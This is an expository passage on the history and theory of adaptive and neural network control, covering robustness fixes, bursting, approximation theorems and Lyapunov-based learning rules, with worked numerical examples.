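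The reason is that the rule with the proof needs the plant's response to lag the command by less than a quarter of a cycle, whereas the MIT rule only needs the plant and the model to be within a quarter of a cycle of each other. The stability proofs ensure the first condition holds at every frequency by assuming that the engineer knows the relative degree. But lag at high frequencies is what engineers know least about. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) derived a stability criterion for slow adaptation using averaging, which replaces the fast signals by their mean effect on the slowly changing parameters. By the end of the decade the criticism was mainstream, and Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) described the earlier successes as "crucially dependent" on exact assumptions about the plant.

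### The repairs and what they cost

Annaswamy and Fradkov list more than a dozen papers between 1979 and 1992 that proposed ways to make adaptation robust. The scalar loop with a = g = d = 1 and two lags, which becomes unstable when k exceeds 16.2, is enough to show how most of the proposals work.

The simplest fix is a dead zone, which stops adaptation whenever |x| is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, k stops at 6 after about 42 seconds and the loop is safe. But x stays at 0.2 for as long as the disturbance lasts, even though a somewhat higher gain would reduce it. The engineer also needs to know how large the disturbance can get. If it is 4 instead of 1, adaptation doesn't stop until k = 21, which is too late.

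Leakage, or σ-modification, constantly pulls the gain back toward zero:

dk/dt = gx² − σk.

With σ = 0.01, k settles where 1/(k − 1)² = 0.01k, which is near 5.3, and x settles near 0.23. But leakage also acts when there is no disturbance. The loop can then rest only where k = 1 and x² = 0.01, so an error of about 0.1 remains in a loop that would otherwise have brought x to zero. (Annaswamy and Fradkov compare modified adaptation rules to regularization in machine learning. Leakage is the same device as weight decay.)

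Error-scaled leakage, or e-modification, tries to avoid that cost by making the leak proportional to the error:

dk/dt = gx² − σ|x|k.

The leakage goes to zero as x does, so the gain can hold steady and the error can vanish. But this gives weaker protection than plain leakage. With the same σ and d = 1, k settles near 10.5, about twice as high as with plain leakage. A disturbance of about 2.5 is enough to push k past 16.2, compared with about 6.1 for plain leakage.

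Projection keeps the gain k within a known range. If the upper limit is 10, k stops there after about four minutes and x stays at 0.11. This works well for an engineer who knows that a is below 10 and that the loop is stable at k = 10, but that engineer could have set k = 10 at the start and skipped the adaptation. Projection is more useful with several unknown parameters, because a single fixed controller may not work for every plant in the permitted range.

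These repairs are easiest to justify against a disturbance with a fixed bound. The error from unmodelled dynamics has no fixed bound, because it grows with the signals in the loop. Normalisation deals with this by dividing the update by a measure of signal size, such as 1 + x². It does almost nothing against slow drift, when x is small, so designers combine it with one of the other repairs. It also slows adaptation when x is growing out of control. Suppose a = 5, g = 1, k starts at 0 and x at 1, with no lags or disturbance. Under the original rule, x peaks at about 5.1. If the update is only divided by 1 + x², k rises by less than 1 per second and takes more than five seconds to reach 5, by which time x has passed 250,000.

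Deliberate excitation adds a probing signal to the command without changing the update rule. It would only harm the scalar controller, because any extra motion raises k. In Rohrs's two-gain example, it can keep both gains from drifting if the probing signal is slow and stronger than the disturbance, but it also keeps the plant constantly moving.

### Bursting

Some adaptive loops run quietly for a long time, oscillate violently, and then go quiet again. Engineers call this bursting. In 1985, control theorist Brian Anderson traced it to a lack of persistent excitation.

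The scalar controller with leakage can produce such a burst. Suppose k has settled at 5.3 and the disturbance then disappears. The deviation x drops to practically nothing, so only the leak acts on k, which falls below 1 after about 170 seconds. The loop is now unstable, but x is so small that its growth goes unnoticed at first. Without noise, x stays small until about 530 seconds after the disturbance disappears, then rises to nearly 1 within a few seconds before the gain grows enough to bring it back down. A little noise makes the burst earlier and smaller.

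Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an example in which the output is exactly right before the trouble starts. The plant is

y(t+1) = θ₀y(t) + c + u(t)

where the designer's model leaves out the constant c. The controller estimates θ₀ as θ̂ and applies u = −θ̂y + y₀ to hold y at the desired value y₀. The loop has an equilibrium at y = y₀ with θ̂ = θ₀ + c/y₀. The output there is perfect, and the estimate is wrong by c/y₀ because it has absorbed the missing constant.

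With θ̂ frozen at that value, each step multiplies a deviation of y by −c/y₀. If y₀ = 1 and c = 0.9, deviations change sign and shrink by a tenth at each step. If c is slightly larger than 1, they grow. During the quiet period the estimate drifts slowly toward its equilibrium, and eventually the output starts to oscillate with growing amplitude. Large oscillations provide informative data because the constant c is small compared with them, so θ̂ moves back toward θ₀. The oscillations then die out, the data stop being informative, and the drift begins again.

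Noise can also produce bursts, because adaptation feeds sensor noise into the gains. Åström's simplest model of this is a stable first-order system whose coefficient fluctuates at random. Its output has a fat-tailed distribution, so very large excursions are much more common than under a normal distribution. Once the fluctuations are strong enough, the variance is infinite, and even a long record of past excursions doesn't reliably predict the size of the next one.

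### What had been resolved by 2005

In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) reviews these episodes, including bursting, the Rohrs counterexample and the unpredictable failures of the MIT rule. He argues that engineers need explanations and remedies for them before they can have confidence in the technology. He describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, which fits the 1982 paper better than the 1985 one.

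These three problems have good explanations. Averaging predicts when the MIT rule will fail, and poor excitation explains both bursting and the drift in Rohrs's simulations. An engineer who knows this can avoid the conditions that cause these failures or add one of the repairs.

Anderson adds that a model identified while one controller is running may be valid only for similar controllers, a problem that better excitation doesn't remove. Data collected at k = 3 may fit dx/dt = x + u very well, and a design based on that fit may then use k = 30, where a delay that barely affected the data makes the loop unstable. An adaptive controller makes this kind of change without anybody checking the new gain first.

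Explaining the failures was also easier than proving how much modeling error a repaired controller tolerates. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists guaranteed robustness margins as its last milestone, well after the repairs of the 1980s. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, still called robustness to unmodeled dynamics a long-standing problem. They solved it for linear plants whose whole state the controller can measure, using a form of projection, and removed an earlier restriction on the plant's initial state.

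*Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) goes further for another classical design. It proves, without assuming persistent excitation, that deviations die out exponentially, that noise has a bounded effect, and that the loop tolerates some unmodelled dynamics and some change in the plant. As usual with projection, the engineer must know in advance a bounded set that contains the plant's true parameters.

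## Neural networks enter control engineering, 1987 to 1994

The 1980 proofs and their later repairs applied mainly to linear plants, in which doubling the input doubles its effect. Robot arms and chemical reactors are nonlinear, and engineers had no general method of designing controllers for such plants. Narendra and Parthasarathy (1990), in *Identification and Control of Dynamical Systems Using Neural Networks*, observed that the stability of nonlinear systems mostly had to be established one system at a time. Narendra, who had co-written one of the 1980 proofs, now turned to neural networks for the plants those proofs didn't cover.

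In *Neurocontrol and Fuzzy Logic*, written in 1990 at the US National Science Foundation, Werbos gives four reasons for the interest. Mathematicians had just shown that networks can approximate almost any function, manufacturers were producing fast parallel chips to run them, students found them easy to learn, and the brain showed that such a controller could work. The chips mattered because slow computation delays the controller's response. Sanner and Akin's network held the pitch of an underwater robot as their simulations had predicted, but they found that computing its output on a single ordinary microprocessor could cause an unacceptable delay.

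The foundation sponsored a workshop on the subject at the University of New Hampshire in October 1988. The workshop led to the book *Neural Networks for Control* (1990), edited by Miller, Sutton and Werbos. According to Werbos, a few people began the workshop by arguing about whether control theorists or neural network researchers were better. They soon dropped the question, and it became clear that the existing work used a handful of designs.

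### Copying a controller, inverting a plant

The simplest design copies a controller that already exists. An engineer records what a human expert sees and does, then trains a network to produce the same actions from the same inputs. Werbos recommends this for skills that people can't put into words, such as riding a bicycle, because a controller built from a cyclist's description would probably fall often. The network can also act faster than the person it copies. A pilot could fly a slowed-down simulation of a new aircraft, and a network trained on those flights could then fly the real aircraft at full speed.

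Direct inverse control needs no expert. The joint angles of a two-jointed robot arm determine where its hand is, and the controller has to find the angles that put the hand at a given point. The engineer moves the arm around, records the angles and hand positions, and trains a network to output the angles for a given position. Miller controlled a real industrial arm this way with an error below 0.1%, while others reported errors of about 4% of the workspace. Werbos suspects that Miller's controller also missed by about 4%, but by 4% of the remaining distance at each step, which would leave 0.16% after two steps and 0.006% after three.

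The method fails when several sets of angles reach the same point. If both links are one meter long and the elbow is bent by 60 degrees, the hand is 1.73 meters from the shoulder whichever way the elbow bends. A network trained to minimize squared error on equal numbers of examples bent each way learns their average, a straight elbow, which puts the hand 2 meters from the shoulder.

### Training through a learned model

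Often nobody knows the right command for the plant, only the right output. To improve the controller's weights, the engineer then has to know how a change in the command would change the output. Narendra and Parthasarathy get this from a learned model of the plant:

1. Feed the plant varied inputs and train a network to predict its next output from recent inputs and outputs.
2. Connect the controller to this network and compare the predicted output with that of the reference model.
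3. Trace the error back through the plant network to the controller, using backpropagation, an efficient way of calculating how the error depends on each weight. Adjust the controller's weights to reduce it.
4. Run the controller on the real plant.

Nguyen and Widrow used this approach to back a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock. Their article was one of eleven in a special issue of *IEEE Control Systems Magazine* that Antsaklis (1990) introduced in *Neural Networks in Control Systems*.

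Some of Narendra and Parthasarathy's own examples are simple enough to skip the second and third steps. In one of them the plant is

y(k+1) = f(y(k), y(k−1)) + u(k)

where f is unknown and k counts time steps. A network N learns to imitate f, and the controller subtracts N and puts the desired behavior in its place:

u(k) = −N(y(k), y(k−1)) + 0.6y(k) + 0.2y(k−1) + r(k).

If N equals f, the plant behaves exactly like the reference model. Otherwise, the difference f − N stays in the loop as a disturbance. In simulation, the controller worked when the network had learned f beforehand from random inputs. It also worked when learning and control started together and both were updated at every step, but the output grew without bound when they were updated only every ten steps.

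Another simulation shows that a model can look more accurate than it is. While the network was learning from a slow sine wave, it matched the plant's output almost immediately, but it no longer did so when learning stopped after 500 steps. It had been adjusting to the latest data without learning the plant's function over the whole range. After 50,000 steps of training on random inputs, the error stayed small when learning stopped.

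The most worrying example has a plant that depends on the last two inputs through u(k) + 0.8u(k−1). Control worked well with this plant, but when Narendra and Parthasarathy changed 0.8 to 1.1, the input grew without limit even as the tracking error went to zero. Once the output is right, the controller can satisfy u(k) + 1.1u(k−1) = 0 by making each input 1.1 times as large as the last, with the opposite sign. After 50 steps the input is 117 times as large. Better learning would not help, because a controller with a perfect model of the plant would do the same. The fourth condition of the 1980 theorems excludes this case. An engineer who watched only the tracking error would miss the problem until the actuator reached its limit.

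Narendra and Parthasarathy acknowledged assuming that the plant's output stays bounded for the inputs considered, that each input affects the very next output, and that the inverses they needed exist. They also warned that gradient methods can become unstable if the steps are too large, and said that work on stable learning rules was in progress.

### Adaptive critics

Training a controller through a model means simulating the effects of its actions step by step. Werbos notes that this method handles randomness badly and must learn offline because its calculations run backward in time. An adaptive critic avoids the simulation by learning to estimate the controller's future performance.

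Let c(x, u) be the cost of taking action u in state x, and J(x) the lowest total cost from x onward. If x′ is the next state and nothing is random, then

J(x) = min over u of [c(x, u) + J(x′)].

This is the central equation of dynamic programming. Solving it exactly, like computing Feldbaum's optimal controller, is infeasible for plants with many variables, so a network called the critic approximates J. After each step, training adjusts the critic's weights to bring the two sides of the equation closer together, and adjusts a second network, which chooses the actions, to lower the predicted cost.

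The most popular version, by Barto, Sutton and Anderson, uses only these two networks and no model of the plant. Werbos says it becomes very slow as the number of variables grows to 10 or 100, because the critic gives only an overall score, like telling students they did badly on an exam without marking their answers. Werbos's own designs add a plant model to calculate how each part of the action affects the future cost.

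Critics are also connected to stability proofs. Under optimal control, the equation gives J(x′) = J(x) − c(x, u). If every state except the equilibrium has a positive cost, J falls at each step, so it is a Lyapunov function. Werbos noticed the resemblance and suggested that for complex plants engineers might learn a Lyapunov function first and verify its properties afterward.

The verification is essential because the critic only approximates J. If its error is at most ε in every state and the actions are optimal, the critic's value is certain to fall only where the cost of a step exceeds 2ε. Near the equilibrium, where the cost is small, the critic's value may rise.

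### What the approximation theorems leave out

A network with one hidden layer has a single layer of units between its inputs and its output, and computes

N(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

where σ is a fixed S-shaped function and the other letters are weights. In 1989 Cybenko, and separately Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, published proofs that such networks are universal approximators. Take any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, however small. Some network of this form stays within the tolerance of the function everywhere in the region, provided it has enough units.

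It is tempting to conclude that if a stabilizing controller exists, a network can stabilize the plant too. But a close fit can fail in the loop. Take the plant dx/dt = x + u and the controller u = −1.01x, which is stabilizing, though only just. Suppose a network matches this controller to within 0.05 whenever x is between −1 and 1, an error of about 5% of the largest output. If its output is 0.05 too high throughout, then

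dx/dt = −0.01x + 0.05

which is positive everywhere in the region. Starting from zero, x passes 1 after about 22 seconds and enters territory where the theorem gives no information about the network. With u = −3x, the same error would merely leave x at 0.025. What counts as a close fit therefore depends on how strongly the original controller stabilizes the plant.

A system can also leave the region when the controller is strong. Suppose u is the acceleration of a trolley with position x and speed v, and the network closely matches u = −x − 2v for positions and speeds between −1 and 1. A trolley that starts at position 1, moving outward at speed 1, leaves that region immediately. The original controller would let it reach 1.21 and then bring it back. The network's output is unconstrained there, so it may push the trolley further away. A network that copies a human expert has the same problem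 when its small errors lead to situations the expert never encountered.

An engineer who has a Lyapunov function V for the original controller can avoid both problems by choosing a region the state cannot leave, such as the set where V is below some value, and a tolerance small enough that V still decreases wherever it has to. The theorem then ensures that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't give the number of units or the weights. Training may stop at a poor fit, and testing the fit at sample points doesn't show how good it is between them.

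### Why one hidden layer can be too few

The theorems cover continuous functions, but some plants need a controller whose output jumps. Sontag (1992), in *Feedback stabilization using two-hidden-layer nets*, showed that the number of layers then matters. The result applies to plants that linear feedback can stabilize near the equilibrium and that some sequence of inputs can bring to it from any state. For each such plant and each bounded region, some network with two hidden layers of threshold units stabilizes the plant from everywhere in the region. For some of these plants and regions, no network with one hidden layer does, however many units it has. Sontag's final report to the US Air Force, *Analysis and Regulation of Nonlinear Systems*, which covers research up to July 1991, summarizes the work.

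The reason is easiest to see in an inverse problem, such as finding the joint angles for a given hand position. A simple example is a telescopic pointer geared to turn twice for each turn of a crank. The network is given a target for the pointer's tip, anywhere in a ring around the axle, and must output the position of the crank handle. Every target has two correct answers, half a turn apart. As the target moves once around the ring, the handle moves half a turn, so the network must jump to the opposite position somewhere to get back to its first answer. The jump is harmless if it happens along a single cut across the ring.

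A threshold unit outputs 0 on one side of a straight line and 1 on the other. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit therefore changes the output by the same amount all along its line. A line that produces the right jump on one side of the ring also crosses the ring elsewhere, where the same jump makes the output wrong. Another unit can cancel the jump only by switching along the same line, which removes it everywhere. A second hidden layer solves the problem because its units can combine the outputs of several first-layer units, which allows the jump to occur along only part of a line.

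Controllers face this difficulty because they also solve an inverse problem. In each state they must find an input that moves the plant to a better state, and the suitable inputs may fall into separate groups. Sontag gives the example of an arm with four links. Disturbances move the first two joints, and the controller must set the other two so that the tip reaches its target. For some link lengths and joint limits, a network with one hidden layer cannot do this, but two layers are enough.

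Sontag reported that most experimental work at the time used one hidden layer because of a mistaken intuition from the approximation theorems. One hidden layer is enough for linear plants and many others, so the result does not mean that those experiments were bound to fail. In a conference version of the paper, Sontag (1991) described the aim as finding the limits of different networks, not offering a practical technique. Like the approximation theorems, the positive half of the result shows that suitable weights exist but not how to find them.

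### Doubts and replies

In 1990 Antsaklis wrote that "the jury is still out" on the best uses of networks in control and called for mathematical rigor. Two years later, Antsaklis (1992) introduced another special issue, again under the title *Neural Networks in Control Systems*, and reported steady progress and fewer blind applications of large networks. But it was still "hard to prove typical control system properties such as stability" for loops containing networks, which Antsaklis found unsurprising given the trouble engineers had had with linear controllers on linear plants. The lack of a stability proof had held back practical use, according to *The Design of Stable Nonlinear Controllers for a Class of Nonlinear Plants*, a paper in NASA's archive.

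In *A critique of neural networks for discrete-time linear control*, Warwick (1995) objected to using neural networks on plants that are linear or that engineers can treat as linear. Warwick argued that, compared with standard adaptive controllers, networks can have far too many parameters, which makes them slow to compute and poor at converging. For example, the plant y(k+1) = ay(k) + bu(k) has two unknown parameters, a and b, while a network with two inputs and ten hidden units has 41 weights. In *Neural networks for linear control*, Warwick (1996) extended the comparison to radial basis function networks, in which each unit responds to inputs near a particular point.

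The cost is real for nonlinear plants as well. In one of their simulations, Narendra and Parthasarathy adjusted 261 weights to learn a cubic function of one variable, which has four coefficients. An engineer who knew that the function was cubic would have done better to estimate the four coefficients. The case for the network rests on not knowing the form of the function, so Warwick's objection is much stronger for linear plants, where the engineer does know it. (Researchers have not abandoned networks for linear plants. Loko, Meurer and Prieur (2026), in *Stabilization of linear finite-dimensional systems using continuous neural networks*, prove stability for controllers with infinitely many units in each layer.)

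Supporters of neurocontrol had several replies. Antsaklis pointed to applications that already worked and thought they would guide the theory. In the 1992 special issue, Narendra and Mukhopadhyay described a system for plants that suffer structural failures. It identifies the type of failure and switches to a stored fallback controller known to stabilize the plant in that condition. A neural network adapts to improve the response only after the switch.

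Werbos went further in *Neural Networks for Flight Control*, a paper for a NASA workshop in August 1994. He argued that formal stability proofs are "obviously not central" for an aircraft that has lost part of a wing, because saving even half of such aircraft would be a great improvement. The argument is good when the controller takes over only after the damage. It is weaker when the controller also runs on healthy aircraft, or might mistake a healthy aircraft for a damaged one, because a failure could then cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened.

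Werbos also expected well-designed critics to be more stable than conventional adaptive controllers. The evidence was promising but came mostly from simulations. Wunsch and Prokhorov reported that conventional controllers and a simpler critic design failed every time on a difficult simulated landing task. They reported that a design with a critic, a plant model and an action network succeeded 80% of the time, by a loose definition of success. In another project, a learning controller readapted to simulated aircraft damage within two seconds, but took ten seconds to a minute in wind tunnel tests.

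Critics modified for high-level planning could in principle coordinate strategic defense, but the changes would make them more autonomous and less predictable. Even Werbos advised against using them where computers might order attacks on people.

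## Neural network learning rules derived from stability proofs, 1991 to 2003

Most neural controllers of the late 1980s learned by backpropagation or a similar method that reduces the squared error of a network's output. Lewis, Jagannathan and Yeşildirek (1999), in *Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems*, explain why this is not enough in a feedback loop. A stability proof needs to show only that the weights stay bounded if the network just predicts what a stable machine will do, but when the network controls the machine, the machine's state can grow without limit even while the weights stay bounded. Sanner, in *Stable Adaptive Neurocontrollers for Spacecraft and Space Robots*, complained that work on neural control often ignored stability and thought experienced engineers had good reason to be skeptical.

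From 1991, several groups applied Parks's method from adaptive control to neural networks. They first chose a Lyapunov function, then a weight update that makes it decrease. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that the MIT rule looks in hindsight as if it came from only the part of a Lyapunov function that measures performance error. The rule leaves out the part that measures parameter error.

### Choosing the update

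Let the plant be

dx/dt = f(x) + u

where f is unknown and the aim is to hold x at zero. The designer picks a set of basis functions φ(x) in advance, for example bell-shaped bumps centered at different values of x. These are the hidden units of a network whose hidden layer doesn't learn. With enough of them, over a bounded region,

f(x) = W·φ(x) + ε(x), with |ε(x)| at most e.

Here W is a list of ideal weights that nobody knows, and ε is the approximation error. The controller uses its current weights Ŵ:

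u = −kx − Ŵ·φ(x).

The term −kx is ordinary feedback, and the network's output is meant to cancel f. Write W̃ = W − Ŵ for the error in the weights. Then

dx/dt = −kx + W̃·φ(x) + ε(x).

Suppose for the moment that the fit is perfect, so ε = 0. The Lyapunov function counts both kinds of error:

V = x²/2 + |W̃|²/(2g)

where |W̃|² is the sum of the squared weight errors and g is a positive number. Its rate of change is

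dV/dt = −kx² + x W̃·φ(x) − (1/g) W̃·dŴ/dt.

The middle term could have either sign, and the designer can't calculate it because W̃ is unknown. But the last term also multiplies W̃, so the two cancel if

dŴ/dt = g x φ(x).

That leaves dV/dt = −kx², and x goes to zero by the same argument as for the scalar adaptive controller. The number g is the learning rate.

The rule resembles backpropagation for the output weights, because each weight changes in proportion to its unit's output times an error. Here the error is the plant's deviation x. Ordinary backpropagation would instead need the difference between the network's output and f(x), which nobody can measure. Lewis and colleagues therefore call their version of the rule unsupervised.

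With an imperfect fit, dV/dt = −kx² + xε(x). This can be positive when |x| is below e/k, and the weights can then drift as they did in Rohrs's simulations. Adding leakage of strength s gives

dŴ/dt = g(xφ(x) − sŴ)

and

dV/dt = −kx² + xε(x) + s W̃·Ŵ.

Two standard inequalities deal with the extra terms. The product xε is at most kx²/2 + e²/(2k), and W̃·Ŵ is at most |W|²/2 − |W̃|²/2. Therefore

dV/dt ≤ −kx²/2 − s|W̃|²/2 + e²/(2k) + s|W|²/2.

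So V must fall whenever

x² > (e²/k + s|W|²)/k.

With k = 2, e = 0.2, s = 0.01 and |W| = 3, the bracket is 0.11, of which 0.09 comes from the leakage and 0.02 from the imperfect fit. V must therefore fall whenever |x| is above about 0.23. It must also fall whenever |W̃| is above about 3.3, which stops the drift.

### Why x can exceed 0.23

V contains the weight error as well as x, so V can fall while x is still growing, and 0.23 is therefore not the final bound on x.

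The simplest example has one unit whose output is always 1. Let f(x) = 3.2, which the network represents as a weight of 3 and an approximation error of 0.2. With g = 100 and both x and Ŵ starting at 0, the deviation x rises to about 0.28 within 0.15 seconds, then oscillates and settles near 0.03. As x rises past 0.23, V is falling because the weight error is shrinking fast enough.

The bound on x comes from the largest value of V at which V might still be rising, which is 5.5/g for g up to 200. V eventually falls to about that level and stays there. Since x²/2 is never more than V, |x| eventually stays within about √(11/g), which is 3.3 for g = 1, 0.33 for g = 100 and 0.23 for g = 200.

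These figures also show how loose the guarantee can be. In the one-unit example, the feedback −2x alone would hold x at 1.6. With the network and g = 1, x settles near 0.03, but the bound from the proof is 3.3. Because that bound is larger than 1.6, an engineer who relied only on it would leave the network out.

The calculation also used |W| = 3, but in practice the engineer doesn't know |W|, because knowing the ideal weights would mean knowing f. Without |W|, the theorem shows that x has a finite bound but doesn't give its value. Lewis and colleagues assume a known upper limit on the ideal weights and describe the assumption as true in every practical situation. A finite limit does exist for any given network and region, but someone still has to supply its value.

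### Fixed units on a grid

The designs of the early 1990s differed mainly in which weights they trained and how they kept those weights bounded. Polycarpou and Ioannou (1991) used projection to keep the weights bounded in a network with fixed bell-shaped units.

*Gaussian networks for direct adaptive control* (Sanner and Slotine, 1992) added a method for placing such units and a backup controller for when the plant leaves the region they cover. The method comes from sampling theory, in which a smooth function can be reconstructed from its values on a sufficiently fine grid. If the designer knows how rapidly f might vary, they can set the grid spacing, and the network has to learn only the output weights.

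Sanner later applied the design to turning a spacecraft. A conventional adaptive controller estimates the six distinct unknown entries of the spacecraft's inertia matrix, but it relies on equations derived by hand. For the network version, Sanner assumed that even the form of the equations was unknown. The network had 1,331 units on a three-dimensional grid and 27,951 weights, all starting at zero. In simulation it soon tracked the desired orientation much better than simple feedback did. It did almost as well when Sanner left the network unchanged and added water drag, as in the tanks where engineers rehearse work in orbit.

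The grid covered only the three rates of rotation, because Sanner assumed that outside forces didn't depend on attitude. Including attitude would add four dimensions to the grid. With just seven grid points along each of those four, the network would need about 3.2 million units.

The designer may also not know the size of the approximation error. *Adaptive bounding techniques for stable neural control systems* (1995) describes a controller that adapts to an unknown bound on this error as well as adjusting the weights. The result is semi-global ultimate boundedness, where "semi-global" means that the designer can cover any bounded set of starting states but may need a different design for a larger set.

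### Training the hidden layer

Training the hidden layer as well can place its units where they are needed, so the network may need far fewer of them. It also makes the proof harder. The terms containing W̃ cancelled above only because the network's output was proportional to its weights, and the output is not proportional to the hidden weights, which are inside the S-shaped functions.

Chen and Khalil proved a result for such networks when the controller samples the plant at intervals. They used a dead zone to prevent drift. Their proof requires the initial weights to be close enough to the ideal ones, which is hard to arrange when f is unknown.

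In 1996 Lewis, Yeşildirek and Liu published a neural network controller for robot arms whose weights can all start at zero. The design uses a straight line to approximate how a unit's output changes with a hidden weight. Suppose a unit computes tanh(hx), the ideal h is 2, and the current estimate is 1.5. At x = 1 the unit's output is 0.905. The straight-line approximation gives an increase of 0.090 when h is corrected, to 0.995, but the true value is 0.964. As before, an update can cancel the straight-line part exactly, and the remaining error of about 0.03 acts like a disturbance.

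If the estimate of h is 0 instead, the straight line predicts 2 and the remainder is larger than the function. The remainder grows with the weight errors and with the plant's signals, so it has no fixed bound. Lewis and colleagues therefore add a feedback term that gets stronger as the weights grow, and they also use error-scaled leakage. They point out that the stability proof for plain backpropagation holds only if there is no approximation error, disturbance or remainder, and that having no remainder means assuming that f is linear.

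The robot arm's physics also simplifies the proof. The Lyapunov function includes a term like kinetic energy, which introduces another unknown term because the arm's inertia changes as it moves. This unknown term cancels exactly because the forces that arise from the changing inertia do no net work. As a result, the same controller works for any arm with rigid links, whereas a standard adaptive controller needs new equations for each type of arm.

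In simulation, Lewis and colleagues used a network with ten hidden units to control an arm with two one-meter links. The network's output started at zero, so ordinary feedback alone controlled the arm at first, and the network gradually took over. Tracking was good, and the weights stayed bounded. In a separate comparison, feedback alone tracked much worse than feedback combined with a network whose hidden units were fixed. The standard adaptive controller performed well when its equations were complete but very badly when any part of them was missing.

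Starting at zero has an odd consequence. If all weights are zero and all learning rates are equal, every hidden unit receives the same updates and they all stay identical forever. Ten units then do the work of one. The stability theorem still applies, because its bound doesn't depend on the network making good use of its units. (Designers can avoid this by giving the hidden weights small random starting values.)

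### Yu and Annaswamy train the learning rule

Sometimes the engineer knows the plant's equation except for one physical constant θ that enters it nonlinearly, for example inside an exponential. The cancellation then fails for the same reason it does with hidden weights. In *Neural Control for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (1995), Yu and Annaswamy used a neural network as the learning rule. The network takes the latest measurements and the current estimate of θ as inputs and outputs the change to make to that estimate.

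Before connecting this network to the plant, they trained it on many sampled combinations of states, true values of θ and wrong estimates. They penalized the network wherever its correction failed to reduce the estimation error by a required amount. In their example, θ lay between 4 and 10, and the network had 700 units and 6,040 training cases. Starting from an estimate of 7, the controller brought the output to zero for all six true values they tried. With an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator that relies on straight-line approximations, some runs diverged or settled at the wrong value.

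Yu and Annaswamy also used this approach for plants whose equations are fully known but for which nobody can work out a stabilizing controller. They chose a Lyapunov function and trained a network controller to make the function fall at 441 sample points. When they tested the controller, the function fell at every test point except close to the target. With a linear controller, it rose at some points farther away.

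Their theorems are local, so they hold only for starting points near enough to the target. They also require the trained network to satisfy the inequalities throughout a region, but training checks them only at sample points. Researchers working with deep networks returned to this problem after 2017.

### Staying where the network fits

The bound on x assumes that the approximation error is at most e, which is true only inside the region where the network fits. But the proof that x stays inside that region uses the bound on x, so the argument is circular.

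Suppose the network fits f only for |x| up to 1, and f could be anything beyond that. In the one-unit example with g = 1, x starts at zero and passes 1 after about half a second. The theorem doesn't cover what happens next.

With g = 100, the starting point can be used to avoid the circularity. V starts at 0.045 and cannot exceed 0.055 while x stays in the region. If x reached 1 for the first time at some moment, the network would have fitted well until then, so V would still be at most 0.055. But V is at least x²/2, which is 0.5 when x = 1, so x never reaches 1. The same reasoning applies to any starting point with |x| below about 0.95.

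Lewis and colleagues also limit the initial tracking error and require enough feedback gain, and they stress that this condition doesn't depend on the initial weights. The one-unit example suggests that the condition is not enough. With g = 1, the system starts with no tracking error and has plenty of feedback gain, but it still leaves the region because the initial weight is wrong and learning is slow. French, Szepesvari and Rogers (1997), in *Uncertainty, Performance, and Model Dependency in Approximate Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, include the weight error in their condition, which then requires a minimum learning speed.

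Sanner and Slotine avoid this circularity with their backup controller. In the scalar case, when |x| is above 1, the controller replaces the network's output with a push of fixed size F toward zero. If F is at least as large as |f(x)|, x moves back toward the region whatever f is. In the full design, this "sliding" term fades in and learning fades out as the plant nears the edge of the region.

The designer must know an upper limit on f outside the region, though a loose one is enough, and the actuator must be strong enough to overpower f there. An engineer with such an actuator could use the sliding term everywhere, without the network, but the push would then reverse direction rapidly around x = 0, which wears out machinery. This design uses the sliding term only as a backup to guarantee stability far from the target, and relies on the network for precision near it. Sanner's simulated spacecraft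 never needed the backup.

### Sensors, signs and actuators

The proofs also assume that the controller measures the whole state. This is reasonable for a robot arm, where the state consists of the joint angles and speeds. French and colleagues point out that for other plants the assumption is much stronger than it looks. Many of the designs describe the plant as a chain in which each state variable is the rate of change of the one before. If the first variable is a concentration in a chemical reactor, the second is its rate of change, which might depend on temperature through an unknown reaction law. Calculating the second variable from a measured temperature would then require the law that the network is supposed to learn.

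French, Szepesvári and Rogers (2002), in *LQ performance bounds for adaptive output feedback controllers*, removed the assumption for plants whose unknown functions depend only on the single measured output. Yang, Jagannathan and Sun (2011), in *Robust Integral of Neural Network and Sign of Tracking Error Control*, estimated the missing variables with a high-gain observer, a filter that infers rates of change from the output. In their simulation, the observer divided by 0.0001 to obtain the joint speeds, which would greatly magnify any sensor noise.

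Like the 1980 theorems, these proofs require the engineer to know which way the input pushes the plant. This direction is known for a robot arm, because a torque accelerates a joint in its own direction. The direction is less certain for an aircraft at high speed, where a deflected aileron can twist the wing so much that the aircraft rolls the opposite way. Yang and colleagues assume the input's effect keeps the same sign everywhere.

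The last assumption is that u takes effect at once. In a textbook exercise, Lewis and colleagues tell students to ignore the electrical response of the motors because it is much faster than the arm. But when the network learns fast, even a small lag matters. With an actuator lag of 0.1 seconds in the one-unit example, the feedback alone remains stable for any k. When the network is learning and k = 2, however, the loop is stable only if g is below about 22. At g = 100, which gave the good bound of 0.33 without the lag, the loop oscillates with growing swings. At g = 22, the proof, which assumes no lag, gives a looser bound of about 0.7.

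Lewis and colleagues say that their learning rule is stable under "a wide variety of unmodeled dynamics". But the theorem covers only disturbances with a fixed bound, which excludes the effect of an actuator lag. (Later chapters of their book extend the design to motors and flexible links, which means modeling those effects.)

### What the network has learned

None of these theorems shows that the network has learned f. In the one-unit example, the weight settles at 3.14 instead of the ideal 3 because it has absorbed most of the approximation error. With several units the mismatch can be much larger, because without persistent excitation many combinations of weights fit equally well. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need not approach the ideal ones, but say this is "of no concern" as long as the weights remain bounded.

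They are right about tracking while learning continues. It becomes a concern if an engineer stops the learning and keeps the network, or uses it as a model of the plant to plan a new maneuver. Leakage makes this worse for networks with local units. The weight of a unit that covers a rarely visited state decays toward zero while the plant is elsewhere, so the network loses what it learned there. With s = 0.01 and g = 1, the weight shrinks by about 63% in 100 seconds.

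Lewis and colleagues use error-scaled leakage, which slows the forgetting. It also changes the tradeoff in the guarantee. With the same numbers as before, V must fall once |x| is above 0.11 instead of 0.23, but the weight error can reach about 6.2 instead of 3.3 before V is certain to fall.

### The cost of a larger network

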